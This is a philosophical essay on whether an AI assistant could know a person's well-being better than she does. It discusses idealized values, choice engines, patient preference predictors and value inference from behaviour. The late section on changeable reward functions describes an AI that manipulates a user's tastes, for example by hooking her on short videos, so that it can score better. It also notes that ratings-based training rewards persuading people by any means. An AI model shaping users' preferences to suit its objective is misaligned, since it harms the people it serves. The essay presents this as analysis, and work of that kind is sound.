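In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) is sympathetic to idealization. His best guess had been that a person should value what an idealized version of them would value, in general and not just for their own well-being. But there are many ways to idealize someone, and he can't find a neutral way to choose between them.

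He thinks that anyone with full information would have to be more like a god than a well-read human, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines and patterns of light. It can't explain why in terms he would understand, and it warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that produced it, but as he is now, he can't tell whether it has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

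He also gives a more ordinary example, in which an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Reading it would seem to him like submitting to brainwashing, but afterwards he would think the book had opened his eyes. Someone designing the altruist's ideal adviser has to decide whether the adviser has read the novel.

People can be torn about how they would like to be idealized, and some would choose methods that lock in their present mistakes, so we can't simply let the altruist decide, even though it is his good that is in question. If we instead ask which method he would choose if he were idealized, we need to know which idealized version of him to ask. The fact that a method produces someone who approves of it does little to justify the method, because successful brainwashing does that too. Adding more checks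 doesn't settle the matter either. If someone proposes that ten copies of him should think for a thousand years, Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

Perhaps all reasonable methods would give the same answer. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously, but nobody knows whether it's true. He also considers accepting some vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Similarly, it would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to. This reply works well for ruling options out, but it's less useful to someone like Lena, who may be choosing between two decent lives.

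Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better thought of as possible advisers, and that people have to choose how far to trust each of them. In choosing, people partly create the selves whose values they will live by. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

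The idea that a person's choice creates the standard for their own good is liberating, but it weakens one of the theory's main attractions, its explanation of how people can be wrong about their own good. They can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, but they can't be wrong in making the choice by the standard it creates. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

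### Choices an extrapolating AI would have to make

These objections matter in practice for proposals like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI has to work out what idealized people would want, but crazy88 and a co-author argue that an AI might escape some of the objections that trouble philosophers. A method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough to be useful, while a definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case. It therefore needn't matter much if the AI can't compare all of Lena's possible lives.

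They suggest a method based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. No single version would have to live every life or suffer amnesia. Sobel also objects that a fully informed person's outlook would keep changing, so Lena-Plus at thirty and Lena-Plus at sixty might give conflicting advice. The parliament offers an answer to this too, since both could have seats.

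The AI would still have to choose the other members of the parliament. crazy88 and a co-author say that if most of the paths would drive a person insane, choosing members at random could let insane members decide the vote. The choice also matters when everyone is sane. In the example of the quiet life and the stage, a parliament with one member for each order of learning splits evenly. If members can trade according to how much they care, the stage may win, because one member prefers it by four points while the other prefers the quiet life by only two. If there are two quiet-first members for every stage-first one, the quiet life wins a simple majority vote.

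More computing power would let the AI predict each member's vote more accurately, but it would not determine whom to seat, which vivid description of a concert to use, or whether an altruist's adviser should read the novel. Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to determine the method of extrapolation too, which leads to Carlsmith's circle. If the AI's designers choose the method instead, their opinions about good thinking will help determine what the AI reports as Lena's wishes.

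An AI could try several reasonable methods and compare the results. The methods would probably all imply that Lena shouldn't sell her violin merely because she wrongly thinks there is nowhere nearby to play. They might give different answers about whether she should leave the town and try to become a soloist. If they do, there may be no answer for a better AI to find, and an AI that picked one method would be making a choice that Carlsmith thinks belongs to Lena.

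### What is left without an ideal adviser

People who give up on the ideal adviser can go back to actual desires. Sobel describes a version from Hubin that counts only what people actually want for its own sake, rather than everything they say they want, and uses information to find out how to get it. On this view, the woman who marries her sweetheart and is disappointed never wanted the marriage for its own sake, and her disappointment is a sign of this. Enoch would ask why these desires should count when others don't. The view also does little to address adaptation, because if Lena has really stopped wanting to play, she has no desire to play left to satisfy.

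A second possibility is to correct only people's factual mistakes. The philosopher Bernard Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs, such as thinking that a glass of petrol is gin and so wanting to drink it. Norlin suggests redefining full information as everything that the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is calm and knows what information is available. Lena has good reason to listen to an adviser who is just herself in those conditions. However, this approach doesn't solve Babbitt's example. It's also unclear how much a person is capable of knowing, since that depends on how long she has to learn and who is teaching her.

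The remaining option is an objective list, which would explain why it is bad for a woman to think she is worth less than her husband, however well informed she is. It has more trouble with matters of taste. According to Bramble, Sobel thinks chocolate ice cream is better for one person and vanilla for another just because of what each prefers, and that it would be strange if desires determined what is good for us only in the case of ice cream. Bramble replies that the better flavour for each person is the one that gives them more pleasure, which he takes to be a particular kind of feeling. Sobel thinks a pleasure is just a feeling that someone wants, so the better flavour would still depend on desire. If Bramble is right, an objective list can explain the ice cream case by including pleasure.

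These views lead to different conclusions if Lena learns about the ensemble, believes what she hears, and still doesn't want to play. Someone who goes by her actual desires, or who corrects only her factual mistakes, would then find nothing wrong with her wish to sell, but someone who believes in objective goods could still think she is losing something.

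## The case that an AI could know a person's good better than the person does

To know Lena's good better than she does, an AI only has to improve on her own judgment, not find her ideal adviser. Lena thinks there is nowhere to play and has misremembered how she felt about music. Mill gave the best-known reason to expect outsiders to fail at this kind of judgment.

### Mill's case for trusting the chooser

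In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill allows others to give a person advice, and even to press it on him, but insists that "he himself is the final judge" in his own concerns. Part of his argument is that people care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false and which they may misapply even when true.

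Mill also thinks that when the public interferes with someone's private life, it usually acts on its own tastes and ignores the pleasure or convenience of the person concerned. The Puritans, for example, tried to put down music and dancing wherever they had enough power.

An AI assistant might avoid some of these problems. It could find the ensemble in seconds, so it may know Lena's circumstances better than she does. If she has used it for years, it doesn't have to treat her as an average former violinist. It also has no dislike of music that it could present as concern for her. But Lena still has first-hand access to how she feels. Mill's point about who cares most is harder to answer, because the assistant has whatever aims its maker gave it, and those may put the maker's profits ahead of her good.

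### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, treats Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as liberals who based freedom of choice on claims about knowledge. He proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help people who lack information or make predictable mistakes, while leaving them free to choose something else. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on his paper, spells out the implication. If people should be free to choose because they know best, the case for leaving them alone weakens once an AI knows more than they do about what information they lack, their biases and what they will want next year.

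An earlier paper, Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024), describes how a choice engine would work. People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. Sunstein is especially interested in present bias, the tendency to give future costs and benefits too little weight. He cites Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, even after ordinary discounting, like 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. A buyer could tell the engine how much they drive, and it could add up the costs over several years and mark one car as the best for them.

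Sunstein's main argument for using AI is that people differ. Calorie labels seem to have a larger effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. An engine that could tell these groups apart could help one and leave the other alone. This is a good answer to Mill's complaint about general presumptions, because the engine would start from facts about the particular person.

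The car is a favourable example, though, because most people want to spend less on fuel if nothing else changes, so the engine only has to do the arithmetic. Sunstein notes that a buyer may pass over the efficient car because she cares more about safety, looks or performance. In that case she hasn't made a mistake, but her purchase looks the same as if she had. He also considers a man called John, who thinks of next year's John as a different person and doesn't much care what happens to him. To call this a bias, Sunstein has to assume that rational people add up their well-being over their whole lives. The assumption is reasonable, but an engine couldn't learn it from data about John.

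Sunstein tried a simple version of this by telling ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs. It suggested eight breeds. He called the answer excellent and said his favorite was the Labrador retriever, which was second on the list. ChatGPT may have saved him some research, but he was the one who knew which breed he liked best and whether the list was good.

The Cosmos Institute thinks Sunstein has left out half of Hayek's argument. Some knowledge about people's own lives doesn't exist until they try things and live with the results, so no system could have collected it beforehand. Whether Lena would enjoy the ensemble after years without playing may be an example. An AI can make an informed guess, but neither it nor Lena can find out until she goes to a rehearsal.

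The essay also describes how an engine could outdo someone without getting any better. If Lena let it make her decisions for ten years, she would get less practice at judging for herself, and her tastes might come to match its recommendations. It would then predict her very well, partly because it had shaped her. As early evidence, the Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments and 17% worse on exams they took without it. Schoolwork is very different from deciding how to live, so this is only suggestive. But because relying on an AI could weaken a person's judgment, a test of whether the AI knows that person's good should use their judgment as it was before they started relying on it.

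### What an AI would have to show

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the normal justification thesis as a test for practical authority. Roughly, a person has authority over someone who would do better at acting on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012. On her version, a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to figure it out herself.

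This test compares the AI with Lena, so the AI needn't be an expert by anyone else's standards. The result can also vary by subject. Lena might have good reason to believe the assistant about the market for violins but none to believe it about whether she loves her partner. Since the judgment is hers to make, she also needs grounds for thinking the AI is reliable, such as a record of how often it has been right.

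When Lena and the AI agree, it makes no difference which of them she trusts. So on yes-or-no questions, the AI is the better judge only if it is right more than half the time when they disagree. It could be right about 95% of all the questions she faces and still be the worse judge, if she is right about 97%.

Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, thinks an authority must also be sensitive to what the other person needs. In one of his examples, a student called Joseph is working on a famous mathematical problem as if nobody had solved it, because he wants to understand it deeply. His supervisor, a superb mathematician, tells him the solution. She has given him a true belief, but she has spoiled what he was trying to do. Croce criticizes accounts like Zagzebski's for limiting what an authority provides to true beliefs, when an authority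 could also provide understanding.

Croce is writing about when someone may interfere with another person's inquiry, but his point applies to advice too. If the assistant told Lena only that she should keep the violin, it might be right, and she would be no closer to understanding why she had wanted to sell. (Even an AI that passed all of these tests might not be entitled to decide for her, since she may have sovereignty over what happens to her own violin.)

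### Predicting what patients would choose

Most of the evidence on whether an AI can predict a particular person's wishes comes from medicine. When patients can no longer speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurate relatives are, researchers ask patients who can still speak which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then ask their relatives to guess the answers. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reports that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time. He takes the figure from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, where it was the average across studies.

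Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a preference predictor that would compare a patient with survey respondents of similar age, sex and so on. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on material from the patient's own life, such as emails and medical records.

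Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, doubted that a P4 could overcome the weaknesses of language models any time soon. They then helped build a similar tool with other machine-learning methods. The prototype reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, according to results from *NEJM AI* quoted in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

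That is slightly higher than the relatives' 68%, but the two numbers come from different patients and different questions, which could easily explain the gap. Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a predictor that always answered "refuse" would be right about 70% of them without using any information about them. To find out whether a system can tell individuals apart, researchers have to check how much it improves on always giving the most common answer.

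Tests of ordinary language models have had similar results. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a further experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% when it was given five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. It did better when the options were obviously different, but those choices are also the easiest to predict without knowing the person. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that accuracy of about 70% comes from data in which people had similar preferences, and that it remains unclear how well models can predict individuals who differ.

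In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. Seeing the examples brought little or no systematic improvement. But when the researchers trained a small neural network for each person on the same 20 decisions, it was right 82% of the time when people had to choose and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained enough information about each person, but the language models failed to use it. The study shows that a system can learn someone's pattern of decisions from very little data. However, these were moral decisions about other people, and predicting them isn't the same as knowing what is good for the person who makes them.

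The highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, is reported in *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* from the National University of Singapore's medical school. The school describes the P4 as a tool that also helps people deliberate, by showing them which of their values support each recommendation and where those values conflict. If participants saw the recommendations before giving their own answers, some of the agreement may therefore reflect persuasion rather than prediction.

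### Simulating people from interviews

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models simulated people after reading interviews with them. They put the simulations' accuracy at about 85%, which would be far better than that of relatives, but 85% is not the share of answers the simulations got right.

The study is by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint describes two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The participants answered a large social survey and then answered it again two weeks later. They gave the same answer about 81% of the time. Simulations based on the interviews matched their answers about 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second number by the first:

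> 69% ÷ 81% ≈ 85%

This is a sensible way to score the simulations, because nobody can expect a model to be more consistent than the people it imitates. But it makes the result look much better than 69% does. The 69% is the figure to compare with the relatives' 68%, to the extent that a social survey can be compared with choices about medical treatment.

The study is also unusual in measuring how well participants' own answers predicted what they would say two weeks later. They did so 81% of the time, and were on average more accurate than the simulation.

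A better simulation could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's own earlier answers do. Suppose that when asked whether she enjoys big parties, Lena says no 90% of the time and yes 10% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts "no" will be right 90% of the time, so it will predict her next answer better than her last answer does. In a sense, the model would describe her more accurately than she would on a given day. But it would only have learned what she usually says, which she could also learn by keeping a diary.

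### Inferring motives from computer use

Other researchers have tried to learn things about people that those people haven't put into words. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *Behavior Latticing* (2026), participants let a program take screenshots of their computers for at least four days. Language models turned the screenshots into plain descriptions of what each person had done, looked for descriptions that conflicted or formed a pattern, and suggested a motive behind them. The models then did the same with the suggested motives from different days to see which ones recurred.

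Nine participants rated the results alongside statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts and habits, giving 174 ratings in total on a scale from −3 to +3. The new system averaged 1.17 and the older one −0.37 on whether a statement revealed something important about who they were. The new system averaged 1.30 and the older one 1.72 on accuracy, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. In a separate test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. They rated proposals that used the inferred motives as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and just as useful in the short term.

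Some participants learned something about themselves from the system. One already knew that he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding contests and what his peers earned. He hadn't connected these habits until the system suggested that he judged himself by external measures. Another said it might have taken a therapist several meetings to reach one of the system's conclusions about her.

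This is the nearest any of these studies comes to an AI knowing a person better than she knows herself, because the system noticed a pattern before the person recognized it. It also seems closer to what Croce wants from an authority, since participants ended up understanding themselves better. However, only the participants judged whether the system was right about them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same vague personality description, and most of them thought it fitted them well. Zhao and colleagues could test for this effect by giving some participants statements about somebody else and checking whether those statements were rated lower.

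The system also made mistakes. It flagged as a problem that one man spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think anything was wrong with that, though he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. The system had described his behaviour correctly but misjudged what was good for him. Another participant thought that several statements about her were skewed because the program had only observed her during spring break. Lena's assistant could easily make the same mistake if it had only observed her since she moved to the town.

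### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that more data about a patient won't solve the problems with personalized predictors, because her emails, posts and records either contain evidence of what she would want or they don't.

If they do, Marchegiani thinks doctors and relatives should look at the evidence itself. Suppose the patient once wrote to a friend that she would rather die than live on a machine. A model trained on that message doesn't retain who she was writing to, how long ago, or whether she was joking. A relative who reads the original can take all of this into account.

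If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still answer, using patterns in its general training data, such as a possible correlation between refusing life support and liking horror films and Chinese takeaways. It may guess correctly, but it is then doing what Rid and Wendler's predictor did, which critics rejected for ignoring the patient's own values. The answer may also sound something like her. Marchegiani adds that it is practically impossible to tell from the answer whether the model drew on her records or on general patterns, and that frightened relatives may assume the answer rests on something she wrote.

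She proposes using AI to search the patient's records for relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or count against a treatment. The next of kin would then decide with the doctors.

The dilemma is convincing about clear statements and about silence, but much of the evidence about a person falls in between. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators, but over twenty years she may have complained about how long her father took to die, hidden an injury so that nobody would fuss over her, and moved house to avoid depending on her sister. None of this shows directly what she would want in intensive care, but together it is some evidence. Marchegiani could reply that her search tool would find all three examples and let the family weigh them. That's true if the tool recognizes that they are relevant, which already takes some interpretation.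 The family would also have to weigh them correctly, and family members guess wrong about a third of the time.

Researchers could test this easily enough. Some relatives would predict a patient's choices unaided, others would do so after reading the passages that Marchegiani's tool finds in the patient's records, and a P4 would predict the same choices from the same records. If the P4 did no better than the relatives who had read the passages, Marchegiani would have a strong case.

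Earp and colleagues published their defence of the P4 a month before Marchegiani's paper, in reply to other critics, but parts of it bear on her argument. They agree that language models are sensitive to a question's wording, but reply that people are too. They accept that a P4 may not consciously grasp a patient's reasons, though they think it might understand them in some weaker sense, and add that patients don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. Mostly they think that people should build predictors and compare them with relatives. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that a P4 couldn't work, but less of a reply to Marchegiani's complaint that a correct guess based on other people's habits doesn't respect the patient.

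### Predictions that nobody can check

Whatever method doctors use, they will hardly ever find out whether it gave the right answer. Earp and colleagues point out that there may be no record of what the patient thought about the treatment, and that she can't confirm the prediction while she is incapacitated. If the doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her so much that she answers differently than she would have before. They also mention the possibility that she is no longer the same person.

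They point out that relatives' guesses are equally hard to check, and conclude that researchers should compare the available methods as well as they can. Researchers could ask competent people what they would want in carefully described situations, then check how well a relative and a P4 each predict the answers. Where possible, researchers could also study patients who are about to lose capacity. They could compare a prediction based only on data from before the illness with what the patient says shortly before losing capacity and again after recovering.

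These are good tests of whether a predictor can stand in for someone who can't speak, but they rely on the assumption that the person's own answers are the right standard, which matters for Lena's case. A healthy person answering questions about a ventilator has to guess what life on one would be like, and such guesses can be too gloomy, as they were about dialysis in Riis and colleagues' study. A P4 that predicted perfectly what a healthy woman would say about dialysis would reproduce her mistake along with her values. That may be acceptable to a doctor who wants to respect her former autonomy by finding out what she would have chosen, but not to someone who wants to know how well her life would go.

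### Agreement with the person

In all the tests of treatment choices, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person said. An AI could outscore the person on such a test only by being more consistent than she is. Even a perfect score therefore can't show that an AI would pass Zagzebski's test on questions about someone's own good, because passing it requires cases in which the person is wrong and the AI is right.

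Adaptation makes this worse. A system trained on Jayamma's words would have correctly predicted that she wouldn't complain about her wages, and it would have scored well by repeating the attitude that Nussbaum thinks we should distrust. Lena's assistant wouldn't need training. She has told it she wants to sell the violin, so it can predict with near certainty that she will say so if asked again tomorrow.

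To show that an AI knows people's good better than they do, researchers would need to measure something other than agreement, and the right measure depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist could ask people facing a decision to forecast how they will feel in a year, have an AI make the same forecast, and then record their moods a year later. AI systems nearly tied with professional forecasters in a summer 2026 comparison, which is some reason to think an AI might forecast more accurately than the people themselves. But those forecasters were predicting public events, and people have private information about their own lives. The hedonist would also learn only about the option each person took, since nobody can record how that person would have felt after choosing differently.

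An informed-desire theorist could test whether an AI can predict how information will change what people want. The AI could predict which of a hundred people in Lena's position would keep their instruments after hearing about a place to play, and which would sell anyway. The people could first predict their own choices. If the AI predicted more accurately, it would know something about their informed desires that they didn't, at least when they were missing only a single fact. This test would be much harder to run for the changes Babbitt has in mind, which might take years and require a different partner.

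Objective list theorists wouldn't accept either result as decisive. They would ask whether people ended up with more friendship or knowledge, which an AI could be better than most people at predicting. But someone would first have to decide what belongs on the list, and that can't be settled by successful predictions.

On all of these theories, the AI also has to infer Lena's values from her words and actions, which can fit more than one set of values. Today it can do something more modest, such as telling her about the ensemble. If she has been writing to it for long enough, it may also be able to find a message from six years ago in which she described coming home from a rehearsal too happy to sleep. That might bring the memory back, or Lena might say she is no longer the person who wrote it.

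## The case that no AI can read true interests off words and behaviour

Lena's assistant now has two messages that seem to conflict. In the old one she describes coming home from a rehearsal too happy to sleep, and in the new one she says she never much cared for music. More messages might not help, because the assistant also has to know how her words relate to what she values. She could write the same messages whether she has changed or has talked herself out of something she still loves.

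### Values and ways of choosing

What a person does depends both on what they value and on how they get from their values to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work back from the behaviour to the values. They describe a person with a short equation:

> p(R) = π

R is the person's reward function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the person's way of turning values into actions, including any biases and bad habits. The policy, π, is what the person does in each situation. The observer sees π and tries to infer R.

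Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case for the observer, who knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly this behaviour. The observer is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to say what the first one is.

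Suppose the fox walks past the grapes. At least three readings fit (the numbers are invented, but they follow Armstrong and Mindermann's construction):

| Reading of the fox | Value of eating | Value of walking on | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher value | Walks on |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower value | Walks on |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Walks on whatever the values are | Walks on |

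An AI that wanted to help would leave the first fox alone and hand the grapes to the second. The third fox wouldn't care what the AI did. To find out which fox it has, the AI might lower the branch. If the fox then eats, that fits the theory that he wanted grapes all along, which seems obvious. It also fits the silly theory that he hates grapes within reach and always does what he values least. His behaviour doesn't rule out the second theory. We reject it because we assume that animals mostly go for what they want. Baber makes the same assumption when she argues that the women of Andhra Pradesh had wanted clean water before they started demanding it.

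When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, the silly readings are about as simple as any reading can be. A programmer could write any of them by describing the fox's behaviour and adding a short line, such as "he wants whatever he does" or "he wants the opposite", and no reading can be much shorter because every reading has to generate the behaviour. The sensible reading, whatever it is, also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses all the fox's values and his way of choosing.

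The sensible reading is probably longer. If the fox has adapted, the program has to include how much less he values fruit he can't reach, how long the effect lasts and whether it is stronger for grapes than for figs. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's anchoring would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is informal, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible reading.

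If they are right, an AI that relied on simplicity would be poor at noticing adaptation. The least odd of the short readings is that the fox wants whatever he does, and an AI that settled on it would take every adapted wish at face value. The mistake could also be serious. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever an AI does without knowing a person's values, it can't rule out values by which its performance is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

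### The consistent person inside

Economists face a practical version of this problem when people's choices conflict. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a snack to eat a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. Nobody thinks that being given a mug is a good reason to value it twice as much, but economists can't infer from that which price is the mistake.

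Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat the inconsistency as an error, work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and judge the person's well-being by that choice. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who purify preferences assume that the inner agent has stable, consistent wants, but they don't explain what reasoning would produce them. Sunstein, who proposed the choice engines, is one of the main targets of this objection.

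Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a vast memory and knowledge of every published fact, and ask whether the position of the cake would stop affecting him. It isn't clear that it would. Joe can know everything about cake and still want it more when it is in front of him. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. But that choice can be checked against a price list, and nothing similar exists for cake or coffee mugs.

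*The econ within or the econ above* argues that preferences can be purified without assuming an inner rational agent. It takes a person's purified preferences to be those of a version of the person whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to the person's real ones. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and intends to have the cake anyway. Her attitudes are inconsistent, and the smallest change that would fix this is to what she intends to eat. A friend could point this out without believing that she has a perfectly rational self inside her.

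This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But it doesn't settle which repair to choose when two are equally small, as they may be with the mug, where an economist could raise one price or lower the other. It also helps little with adaptation, because adapted people can be perfectly consistent. The fox, for example, thinks the grapes are sour and doesn't want them. Lena's claim that she never cared does conflict with her old message, but the smallest repair is to correct her memory. She would then say that she used to love music and no longer does, and she would still sell the violin.

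### Who chooses the assumptions

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think that an AI will need some too. For example, it might assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. Either assumption would rule out most of the strange explanations of a person's behaviour.

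It might also help to look at how a person reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is acting confidently. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is even better. Her move is the same either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which she wanted. That inspection is difficult because a brain, unlike a well-written program, doesn't come with labels showing what each part is for.

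So the result shows that neither an AI nor Lena's friends can learn what she values from her words and behaviour alone. It doesn't show that an AI can't know what she values. A language model may even start with an advantage, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it explaining other people's behaviour, and it has probably picked up many of the assumptions that people share.

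People don't share all of the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's values therefore also reflects the culture and personality of whoever gives it. An AI that had learned how to interpret Jayamma's silence from the owners of the brick kiln would conclude that she was content with her wages, while one that had learned from Nussbaum would conclude from the same silence that she had adapted.

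Economists have to make a similar choice. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, their approaches differ mainly in the assumption they use to infer from behaviour the preferences that matter for welfare. One approach assumes that those preferences don't depend on context, and another makes the consumer the final judge of what they are.

The company that trains an AI assistant makes most of these choices, whether or not it notices. It could let Lena choose instead, by asking her how to interpret her messages. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would settle the matter, because people's judgments of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. That is a fair reason not to treat her answer as final, but outsiders' judgments vary too, so it isn't a reason to prefer the company's interpretation.

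### When the adviser changes the taste

The argument so far assumes that the AI only observes people, but an AI can also influence what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An AI that talks to someone every day has many more chances to help create the wishes it later infers.

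Developers usually train AI systems as if people's wishes were fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a reward function at each moment, and the AI's actions can change it. Earlier and later versions of the person may then score the same life differently, and the designers have to decide which version's scores to use.

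Suppose Lena spends her evenings quietly and scores a year of this at 6 out of 10. The assistant could instead get her hooked on an endless stream of short videos. By her present tastes, a year of videos scores only 2. But after the first year her tastes will have changed, and she will score each further year at 9. The totals over three years depend on whose scores the designers use:

| Whose scores count | Leave her tastes alone | Shift her tastes | What the AI does |
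|---|---|---|---|
| Lena as she is now | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Leaves them alone |
| Lena as she is at the end | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | Shifts them |
| Lena as she is in each year | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | Shifts them |

If the assistant leaves Lena's tastes alone, they stay the same, so that column never changes. How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Over two years, scoring each year by Lena's tastes at the time gives 12 for leaving her alone and 11 for the videos, so the videos come out ahead only if the AI plans for three years or more. Carroll and colleagues think systems that recommend content to maximize clicks over time work roughly like the last row. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the middle row, which rewards winning people over by whatever means work.

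Suppose that the assistant talks Lena into joining the ensemble instead. She has lost interest in music, so by her present tastes a year of rehearsals scores 2, but after a year she loves it and scores each further year at 9. These are the same numbers as in the case of the videos, where it seems obvious that the assistant should leave her alone, yet many people who would object to the videos would be grateful for the ensemble. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in their own examples can also reverse our judgment while the mathematics stays the same. An AI therefore can't work out which influence is acceptable from the mathematics alone. Their examples already assume that the AI knows how every version of a person would score each option, so solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would still leave that question open.

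Using only the present self's scores would preserve whatever tastes the person happens to have when the AI arrives. If Lena first consulted the assistant after years of mockery, it would treat her indifference as the standard and might work to keep her indifferent. The rule can also backfire. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The AI goes on encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet.

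Another rule is to score each outcome by the tastes the person would have developed without the AI. Lena's town and partner would have shaped those tastes, so the rule seems poorly suited to protecting her from adaptation. Carroll and colleagues also propose a much stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This rules out both the videos and talking her into the ensemble, because the present Lena prefers 6 to 2. The assistant could still mention the ensemble if no version of Lena would mind hearing about it. In several of their examples, the rule permits only inaction.

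They compare eight rules, and each either encourages unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be much use. Even so, they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change. Their examples are deliberately simple, and prove that each rule can go wrong but not that it often does.

### What conversations with Claude show
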